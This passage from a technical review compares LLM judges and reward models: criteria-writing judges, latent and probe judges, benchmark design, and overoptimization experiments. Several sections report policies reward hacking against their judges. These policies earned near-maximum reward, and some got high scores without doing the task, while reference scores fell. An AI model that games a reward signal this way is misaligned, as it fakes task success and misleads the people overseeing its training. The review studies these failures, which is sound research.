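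In the researchers' tests, the number of sets of criteria mattered more than the number of evaluations per answer. With four sets and two evaluations per answer, the judge averaged 77.4 over five benchmarks. With two sets and four evaluations, which requires 18 pieces of text instead of 20, it averaged 74.4. With one set and four evaluations, it averaged 72.7. GRPO can't train the judge to write criteria when there is only one set, because there is no other set to compare it with. The lower one-set score is therefore the most direct evidence in these studies that training the criteria is worthwhile, although that version also trained on fewer than half as many pieces of text as the four-set version.

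CE-RM-4B scored 77.4, higher than the 73.8 scored by the best 8B pointwise judge that Hu and colleagues tested. Averaging four evaluations raised its score to 80.2. This gain was larger than the one DeepSeek-GRM got from repeated judgments, measured against its single most probable judgment.

The researchers emphasise that the judge needed only about 5,700 training pairs, but selecting those pairs took far more work. They started with a public set of 80,000 pairs and kept about 12,000 that were difficult for a small model. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, wrote three sets of criteria for each of these pairs and did six evaluations per set, which comes to roughly 216,000 evaluations.

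### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

In the 460-step training run described earlier, the policy writes two answers to each of 88,320 prompts. To reward them, CE-RM-4B would have to write about 265,000 texts, one set of criteria and two evaluations per prompt. DeepSeek-GRM, with 32 votes per prompt, would write about 2.8 million. Liu and colleagues note that a computer cluster can produce the votes in parallel, so developers needn't wait 32 times as long, but they still have to pay for the computation. A scalar model would need to produce only 176,640 quick scores, one per answer.

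A judge can use less compute by skipping written reasoning on easy cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called E-GRM, which first generates several short answers in parallel. If at least 80% agree, it outputs the majority answer. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. The short answers agreed in about 58% of the benchmark examples, so the judge needed no written reasoning for those.

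If five short answers take 50 tokens together and a written judgment takes 500, the average cost falls from 500 tokens to

$$50 + 0.42 \times 500 = 260.$$

E-GRM showed no obvious loss of accuracy. On RM-Bench, it scored 70.1 with 7 billion parameters and 76.4 with 14 billion, compared with 70.2 and 76.1 for RM-R1. However, the two judges differ in more than when they reason, and E-GRM's scoring model may have made up for accuracy lost elsewhere.

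Agreement is also an imperfect sign that a question is easy. If a judge chooses between two answers by guessing, at least four of five guesses will agree 37.5% of the time. A judge with a strong position bias will nearly always agree with itself, and will then skip the reasoning that might have corrected it. Xue and colleagues show that a judge is often consistent without reasoning. A developer who wants to use less reasoning also needs to know how often those consistent verdicts are right.

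### Compressing the reasoning

In October 2026, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, described a judge that keeps its intermediate steps but doesn't write them in words. A language model normally produces one token, converts it to a list of numbers called an embedding, and reads that back in before producing the next. Their judge, LatentGRM, reads back a mixture of several likely tokens instead:

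$$z_i = \sum_{v \in S_i} \alpha_{i,v}\,E[v],$$

where $E[v]$ is the embedding of token $v$, $S_i$ is the set of the most probable tokens at step $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{i,v}$ add up to one. Each mixture stands for about eight tokens of written assessment.

In the first stage of training, one model compresses the beginning of a written assessment into these mixtures, and another learns to reconstruct the rest of the assessment and the verdict from them. In the second stage, the judge learns to produce the mixtures itself from only the question, the criteria and the two answers. Both stages distill from 35,612 written assessments and use no reinforcement learning. Another model, not LatentGRM, writes the criteria beforehand.

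Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge trained on the same data to write out its assessments. With five votes and 8 billion parameters, LatentGRM averaged 69.0 over eight tests and the writing judge averaged 68.1. On the four tests where the researchers measured reasoning steps and time, LatentGRM used about one-ninth as many steps and completed the whole judgment six to seven times faster.

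LatentGRM's small lead comes almost entirely from one test, Focus, where it scored 87.5 and the writing judge scored 81.1. Over the other seven tests, both average 66.3. A cautious reading is that compression did not reduce overall accuracy, which is useful to anyone paying for millions of judgments. The result shows that a judge can work without writing out its reasoning, though LatentGRM still goes through a series of intermediate steps, which it learned from written assessments.

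Compression also makes a judgment harder to inspect. The researchers trained a separate model to turn the mixtures back into text, but a fluent reconstruction may leave out what decided the verdict. To test more directly whether the criteria mattered, they rewrote one criterion for each of 398 pairs of answers to favour a particular answer, and the judge's preference moved towards that answer. It also moved when they left the criteria in the prompt unchanged and only inserted the mixtures that the judge had produced under the rewritten criterion. This shows that the mixtures carry information about the criteria.

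### A small probe as the judge

The cheapest alternative is to read the verdict from inside the model before it writes anything. In August 2026, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on science questions that came with a list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, a small language model reads the question, the answer and the criterion. A probe, which is a simple classifier, then takes the model's internal representation $h$ at the last token and computes the probability that the answer meets the criterion:

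$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, leaving the language model unchanged. The reward for an answer is the weighted average of these probabilities.

On a fixed set of answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.443 for agreement with GPT-4o when it had to write its verdict, while a probe on the same model scored 0.835. These scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that answers meet and criteria that they fail. The written verdicts were usually too generous. For example, one criterion required an answer about stars to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The answer mentioned only that fusion turns hydrogen into helium, but the model accepted it in its written verdict, while the probe correctly rejected it.

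Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO several times, changing only the judge, and used GPT-4o to score each policy on 100 held-out questions.

| Judge | Policy's final score | Judge-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.232 | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 2.33 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.594 | 24.98 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | – |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | – |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | – |

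The 1.7B probe used less than a tenth of the generative judge's computing time, and the policy trained with the probe scored higher. But the experiment doesn't measure the value of written reasoning, because both judges gave immediate verdicts. The generative judge was prompted to output 0 or 1 with no explanation.

It also compares a judge trained for the task with one that was not. The probe was trained on 3,766 of GPT-4o's verdicts, which cost about $2.43, while the generative judge was an ordinary Qwen3 model. GPT-4o also graded the policies, so the probe had in effect been trained to predict the final grades. Fine-tuning the generative judge could have narrowed the gap, since it raised the score of the 1.7B model's written verdicts on the fixed answers from 0.443 to 0.708.

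Even without these problems, the policies' scores are too close to show which judge is better. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.573 to 0.708 for the policy trained with the probe and from 0.523 to 0.662 for the policy trained with the generative judge, and each policy comes from a single training run. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on 72 of 100 questions, but this comparison did not include the policy trained with the generative judge.

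The saving in time is more certain, though the difference in judge-hours overstates it. The generative judge has 4.7 times as many parameters as the probe's model, which probably explains much of the 10.7-fold difference in judging time. Judging is also only part of a training run, and much of it happens in parallel. The full run took 11 hours 12 minutes with the generative judge and 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe, a ratio of 1.26.

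The larger probes did worse than the 1.7B one, which Xie and colleagues attribute to nearly identical scores. In eight groups of answers from late in training, the 8B probe scored every answer above 0.95, and scores within a group typically differed by only about 0.0005. Standard GRPO would scale these differences up into full-sized advantages, so the policy may have been learning mostly from noise. One of the policy's answers repeated the label that introduces an assistant's reply, and GPT-4o gave it zero. The 8B probe trained the worst policy even though it had agreed with GPT-4o on the fixed answers more closely than any other judge in the table (0.864).

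## What fixed benchmarks measure

Most published claims about judges, like the 8B probe's high agreement with GPT-4o, are based on tests that use a fixed set of answers. Researchers collect the answers in advance, label the better ones, and measure how often the judge agrees with the labels. This rate, the judge's static accuracy, depends on where the labels come from and which answers the researchers chose.

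### Where the labels come from

| Benchmark | Size | Answers per item | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts | 2 | Earlier datasets, with checks by hand |
| RM-Bench | About 1,330 prompts | 3 right, 3 wrong | Correctness, with style varied on purpose |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | 2 | Votes by chatbot users |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts | 32, compared in pairs | Known answers and software tests |
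| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 2 | Known answers and software tests |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 4 in most domains | Programs, people and language models |

*RewardBench* (2024) pairs each of its chat, reasoning and safety prompts with one better and one worse answer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people wrote the better answers to the mathematics problems, while a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the worse ones. The human solutions are much shorter, so a judge that prefers short answers can score well on these problems without checking the mathematics.

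PPE, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024), avoids this mismatch. Its human preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For the correctness part, one of four models answered each question 32 times, and a program marked the answers. Each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the errors are ones the model made naturally.

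*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to harder questions, using only GPT-4o's answers. The researchers reasoned that a model that sometimes fails a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the test may be unusually hard for GPT-4o. They also removed answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could have learned to spot the format instead of the error.

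*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unpublished questions from real users. The judge usually has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but the four-answer format explains some of the drop. Even if the questions were no harder, a judge that picks the right answer in 90% of pairwise comparisons would rank it above all three wrong answers only 73% of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent.

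Some labels in RewardBench 2 are more reliable than others. A program can check whether an answer follows an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual questions, two language models classified each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers kept it if the models agreed. But two models can make the same mistake. When Gehrmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, they agreed with each other 89% of the time, although the language models he tested matched the human labels only 70–74% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges with that accuracy would agree about 60% of the time. Some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

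### What counts as a correct verdict

RM-Bench tests whether style distracts a judge from correctness. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes how its scoring works. Each prompt has three right and three wrong answers, in a concise style, a detailed plain style, and a detailed style with formatting. The judge's scores for the right answers are compared with those for the wrong ones, which makes nine comparisons. In this invented example, correctness is worth half a point and each step up in style is worth a full point:

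| | Wrong, concise: 5.5 | Wrong, detailed: 6.5 | Wrong, formatted: 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise: 6 | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Right, detailed: 7 | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right, formatted: 8 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The judge gets six of nine comparisons right, or 67%. It gets all three same-style comparisons on the diagonal right, which shows that it can detect the error, but it gets all three "hard" comparisons wrong, in which the right answer has the plainer style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat random guessing on hard comparisons.

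JudgeBench controls for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Suppose a judge that never declares ties is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and right in only one order on the other 20%. Its expected accuracy would be 70% if each pair were shown once in a random order, but it scores 60% under JudgeBench's rule.

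A pairwise judge that guesses at random scores only 25% under this rule, because it must pick the better answer in both orders. The same is true of a training reward for consistent verdicts. A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score in either position, so random scores would still earn it 50%. In the J1 comparison, an untrained 70B Llama model scored 48.6%, which is well above guessing for a pairwise judge but would be no better than guessing for a scalar model.

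### Scores in late 2026

The newest results for specialised judges come from two November 2026 papers with the same lead author. STEP-GRM (Chen and colleagues, 2026) receives a reward for its verdict on each criterion as well as for its final choice. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to identify which differences between two answers should decide the preference. The table compares both with three other judges, and its last four columns cover the parts of RM-Bench.

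| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM, 8B | 87.2 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |
| JudgeLRM, 8B Qwen3 version | 82.2 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 86.7 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Skywork scalar model, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 91.9 |

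The RIGHTDIFF paper reports that its judge outperforms all open-source reward models, but every generative reward model in its comparison has 7 or 8 billion parameters. In 2025, the 70B version of J1 had already scored higher on both benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 had reached 88.6% on RM-Bench. The November scores are strong for small judges, but they do not show how well the largest current models judge.

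RewardBench no longer separates strong judges well. Skywork, a scalar model from 2024, scores about as high there as J1 and EvalPlanner, but falls behind much smaller judges on RM-Bench. RM-Bench's safety questions also no longer separate the judges well, since all five score between 91% and 94%. The judges still differ widely on its mathematics, code and chat questions.

On RewardBench 2, the best mid-2025 scores were already above 96% for safety and for staying on topic. Following precise instructions had more room for improvement, with a best score of 66.3%, but that domain has only 160 items, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which gives a margin of about five points for a judge that scores 70%. In the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), early reward models scored 59–64% on JudgeBench, a spread about as wide as that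 margin.

Different papers may also test on different parts of the same benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the RewardBench 2 items that have several equally good answers, and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 to develop its method. That leaves only 60 precise-instruction items for testing, so each one changes the score in that category by 1.7 points.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models as judges in September 2026, using pairs from 17 public sources. Average agreement with the labels was 66.5%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 63.8% and a 27-billion-parameter one scored 70.8%, a modest gap given the difference in size.

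The researchers also had every judge compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. For each source, they fitted weights that combined these comparisons into a verdict, without changing the judge. Average agreement rose to 72.0%. The 4B model reached 69.5% and the 27B model 74.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.0 points to 4.8. Some of the gap therefore came from how well each model's weighting of the attributes matched the labels, but most of it remained.

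RM-Bench contributed far more to that improvement than the other sources. The average gain was 5.5 points with it and 4.0 without it, which implies a gain of about 29 points on RM-Bench alone. Cao and colleagues attribute this to clear style differences that made the labels in their RM-Bench pairs easy to predict. A judge that makes all nine comparisons cannot use style to predict the answer, because each style appears equally often among the correct and incorrect responses, but a subset of the pairs can lack that balance.

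### How the ranking depends on the test

DeepSeek-GRM scored higher than Liu and colleagues' scalar model on RewardBench but lower on both parts of PPE. Adding three other judges from their comparison makes the disagreement between the tests even clearer:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B scalar | 94.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B scalar | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
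| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B generative | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek's 27B scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 |

Of these five judges, the highest and lowest scorers on RewardBench swap places on both parts of PPE. Not every judge fits this pattern, but a developer who chose among the five by RewardBench score alone would pick the one that agrees least with human votes.

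A model's scores can differ between benchmarks partly because the tests favor different qualities. Cao and colleagues found that preferred answers tended to be longer than rejected ones in Nectar, a preference dataset, but shorter in part of PPE. Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the old and new versions of that benchmark agreed more closely for their own models, which they had not tuned to either version, than for other developers' models.

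An average score can also hide large differences in what models do well. In mid-2025, an 8B scalar model from Skywork led RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5%. Gemini scored 12 points higher on mathematics, while Skywork's model scored 18 points higher on recognising answers that stayed on topic. Gehrmann doubts that a general ranking can be very useful, because what a reward model should favour depends on the developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse.

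### Predicting best-of-N results

A benchmark score is useful to a developer if it predicts how well a judge will do its job. Benchmark scores predict this fairly well for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

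Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.75 in a more artificial experiment. They trained ten scalar reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the reference judge and measured how much of the possible improvement the other nine could deliver:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

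Here $J$ is the average score from the reference judge, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the imperfect judge, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the reference judge. If optimising with the reference judge raises the score from 2 to 10, and optimising with the imperfect judge raises it from 2 to 8, the result is 0.75. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different results. Real judges may be even harder to predict, because their errors are less random than flipped labels.

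How researchers build the test matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues compared 14 mathematics reward models on 16 test designs. For each model, they measured how far its own score and the true score drifted apart as it chose among up to 1,024 answers. They report $r^2$, the share of the variation in this drift that the test scores account for. (A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an $r^2$ of 0.76.)

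| Right answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one answer | Three styles of one answer | 0.41 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 |

The first row resembles RewardBench's mathematics section, and the third resembles RM-Bench. A test made from varied answers predicted the drift far better than one made from restyled versions of the same answer. Wen and colleagues also found that, for a fixed labelling budget, collecting more answers per prompt helped more than adding prompts.

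### Predicting the results of training

Frick and colleagues used nine scalar reward models to train copies of an 8B Llama model. The original Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each reward model, the researchers used DPO to train a copy on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was the one it scored highest. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

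The best of the trained models scored 1216 on Arena, compared with 1178 for the original model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including both Skywork models, which had ranked near the top of RewardBench. Accuracy on PPE's human preferences correlated with the Arena results at 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

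Nine models are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for the researchers having compared many measures before highlighting the best. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average score, which would make sense if training exploits weaknesses.

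The experiment used DPO on a fixed batch of answers, so the policy never wrote new answers in response to the reward. Wen and colleagues tested online reinforcement learning with PPO, and their correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. It fell much further within mathematics, where accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very weak ones produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 trained about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy. In this range, something other than the reward model's accuracy limited training, which counts against the bottleneck argument, at least for an 8B policy on these tasks. The policy often did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of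 prompts, even if the reward model had one of the highest scores. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but "not sufficient".

Kim and colleagues got better predictions for PPO in mathematics, with an $r^2$ above 0.83 for the best test design. The best design for PPO differed from the best design for predicting drift in best-of-N. One design with an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for drift reached only 0.74 for PPO. Even a carefully designed test may therefore need adjusting to the training method.

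Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart scores are. A judge that gives two answers 0.50 and 0.51 has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model's scores vary little across the policy's answers, training can be very slow. GRPO's rescaling removes this problem but can amplify noise, as it may have done with the 8B probe.

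None of these training experiments used a generative judge trained with reinforcement learning, so their findings may not all apply to such judges. For example, mismatched base models might not be a problem for a judge that reads answers as ordinary text.

### Why fixed answers miss some errors

A fixed test contains answers from models that never trained against the judge. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes a judge score it 0.5 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark the size of JudgeBench has 700 answers, so there is about a 50% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If exactly one does, the mistake changes the judge's accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

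In best-of-16, at least one candidate will contain the phrase for about 1.6% of prompts, so the damage is limited. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase more common. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the share with the phrase rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Training may stop long before that point, or the policy may never produce the phrase, but the benchmark score would be almost the same in either case.

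Newer questions would not solve this. Frick and colleagues can refresh PPE with recent votes, which helps when a judge was trained on the old ones, but the new answers would still come from models that were not trained to maximize this particular judge's score.

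## Experiments that train a policy against a judge

To find out how well a judge works as a source of reward, researchers have to train policies on it and then check whether those policies have really improved. Having people compare thousands of outputs from dozens of training runs would cost too much, so most experiments use a stronger model instead.

### A model in place of human raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the design for these experiments. The researchers treated the scores of a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. They used this reference model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. Because the reference model could easily score any answer,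 they could track each policy's quality by this standard throughout training.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the reference's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the reference's score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$.

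Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was about the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ shrank as the models grew. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the policy's score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1 and comes at a divergence of 106, but the score still declines after that.

A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. At any given KL distance, the policy's reference score was the same with or without the penalty, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for more capable policies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall with DPO-style methods, which need no separate reward model.

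As Gao and colleagues acknowledged, the design can't detect a difference between what the reference rewards and what people want. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family as its reference. It points out that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve up or down, so it can't make the reference score fall while the training score rises. This is a good defence against false alarms, but not against missed cases. If a policy finds outputs that both judges overrate, both curves rise and the run looks like a success.

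### Reasoning judges that imitated the reference

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues applied the design to generative judges. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, which scored answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 scored answers to train judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to output a score without reasoning first. The main reasoning judges learned to reproduce the reference's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO.

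The researchers used these judges to train three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. To get a finer reward, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. The reference scored each policy on 1,000 held-out requests at different points in training.

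The next table shows the judges' agreement with the reference on 738 fixed answers, alongside what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Large errors lower the score more than near misses do.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's reference score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Fell: reward hacking |
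| Answer-only, 14B, given the reference's criteria | 89.7 | Fell: reward hacking |
| Reasoning, GRPO alone, 4B | 85.1 | Low: reward hacking |
| Reasoning, GRPO alone, 8B | 86.0 | Low: reward hacking |
| Reasoning, distilled then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, distilled then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | High |

Most of the policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge they trained on. But answer-only judges of every size led to reward hacking, with the policies' scores from the reference rising and then falling. With larger judges, the scores peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues had found. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the 14B answer-only judge prevented the decline.

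With the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained against the 1.7B answer-only judge, but then also declined.

When the researchers read the high-scoring outputs, they found that these policies had got high scores without doing the task. The policies also scored well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 is not a very independent check, since OpenAI made both it and the reference.

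The table therefore does not separate judges that cause reward hacking from judges that prevent it. Policies also exploited the distilled judges. The high scores probably arose because those judges had learned the reference's mistakes along with its reasoning, so the reference could not detect those mistakes.

### What the reasoning judges needed

A judge's static agreement with the reference explains little of the difference in policy quality. The 14B answer-only judge agreed with the reference more often than the distilled 4B judge, yet the reference rated the policies trained against it far lower. Two 8B reasoning judges both scored 85.99 on agreement but also produced different results. One had trained with GRPO alone, and the policies trained against it ended up reward hacking. The other had learned from shorter reasoning the reference generated at medium effort, and it produced better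 policies, especially when they started from Qwen2.5.

Liu and colleagues distilled 8B judges at three levels of effort:

| Reference's effort setting | Judge's average reasoning length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained on the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking of the three, and those trained on the high-effort judge had the highest average reference scores. The judges that reasoned longer also had higher agreement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The high-effort judge wrote about 23 times as much as the low-effort one. Training a policy for 1,200 steps took around 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, half of which ran the judge.

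Reasoning alone was not enough either. An untrained Qwen3 4B model that reasoned before scoring quickly gave higher rewards to the policies trained against it, but their reference scores improved only a little.

Liu and colleagues also trained 8B pairwise judges, and rewarded each answer by the share of other answers in its group that it beat. The answer-only judge picked the reference's choice 90.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8%. The training results followed the same pattern as with pointwise scores, but they tested only one policy because pairwise training took about six times as long.

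### Answer-only judges ahead in seven of eight settings

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. The task was writing short stories, and the reference was a 32B Qwen3 model that gives its verdict immediately. It had learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

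The reference then relabelled about 22,000 pairs, which were used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges were trained on the reference's verdicts by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO alone. Their consistency bonus cancelled out, so they were in effect rewarded only for correct verdicts.

The experiments trained the policies with online DPO, which takes its pairs of responses from the current policy, in runs like the earlier 460-step example. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the training program dropped the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other.

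On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But policies trained on answer-only judges usually did better than those trained on reasoning judges. To measure this, Raychev and colleagues had the reference compare stories from different policies and converted the results into Elo ratings. The table shows the Elo lead of the best version of each policy trained on an answer-only judge over its counterpart trained on a reasoning judge. The last column converts that lead into an expected share of wins.

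| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The answer-only judge won in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. The intervals account only for the sampling of comparisons, not for random variation between training runs, and each policy comes from a single run. The settings also overlap, since four use the same pair of 4B judges.

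A policy's Elo rating could change a lot within a few training steps. In a separate set of ratings, a policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge led a policy trained against the same model without judge training by 577 to 414 at step 450, but trailed it by 501 to 542 at step 460. A run's highest rating could therefore be partly luck, but averaging each run's five best ratings also put the answer-only judge ahead in seven of eight settings.

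Policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the reference's rating fell from 803 to 501.

Training a judge for longer did not always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps during its GRPO training and used each to train a policy. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%). This result rests on one policy per judge.

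### Whether the winning stories were better

The policy's stories could be repetitive even when the reference rated them highly. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line. A person reading ten of them would notice immediately, but the judge couldn't detect the repetition because it compared only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt. If both began with that line, it couldn't affect the verdict.

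Raychev and colleagues also had a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the policy trained against the answer-only judge in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. The total of 42 out of 80 is close to an even split, and they call the check inconclusive.

The second judge may still favor the answer-only policies, but probably by much less than the reference does. If the Elo ratings predict individual comparisons well, the reference would have chosen the answer-only policy in about 60 of the 80 comparisons, 27 in the first setting and 33 in the second. The upper end of the 95% interval around the second judge's result is 63%, or about 50 wins.

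### Why a good judge can be a poor source of reward

Studies of scalar reward models had already found that static accuracy predicts training results poorly. The newer experiments show the same gap for generative judges, and Raychev and colleagues explain how it could arise in DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has favoured the better story over the worse one, measured in log-probability relative to the frozen reference copy of the policy. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it reverses the label. Subtracting gives

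$$\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\Delta,$$

so a wrong label changes the gradient by $\beta\nabla_\theta\Delta$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The size and direction of this change depend on the two stories.

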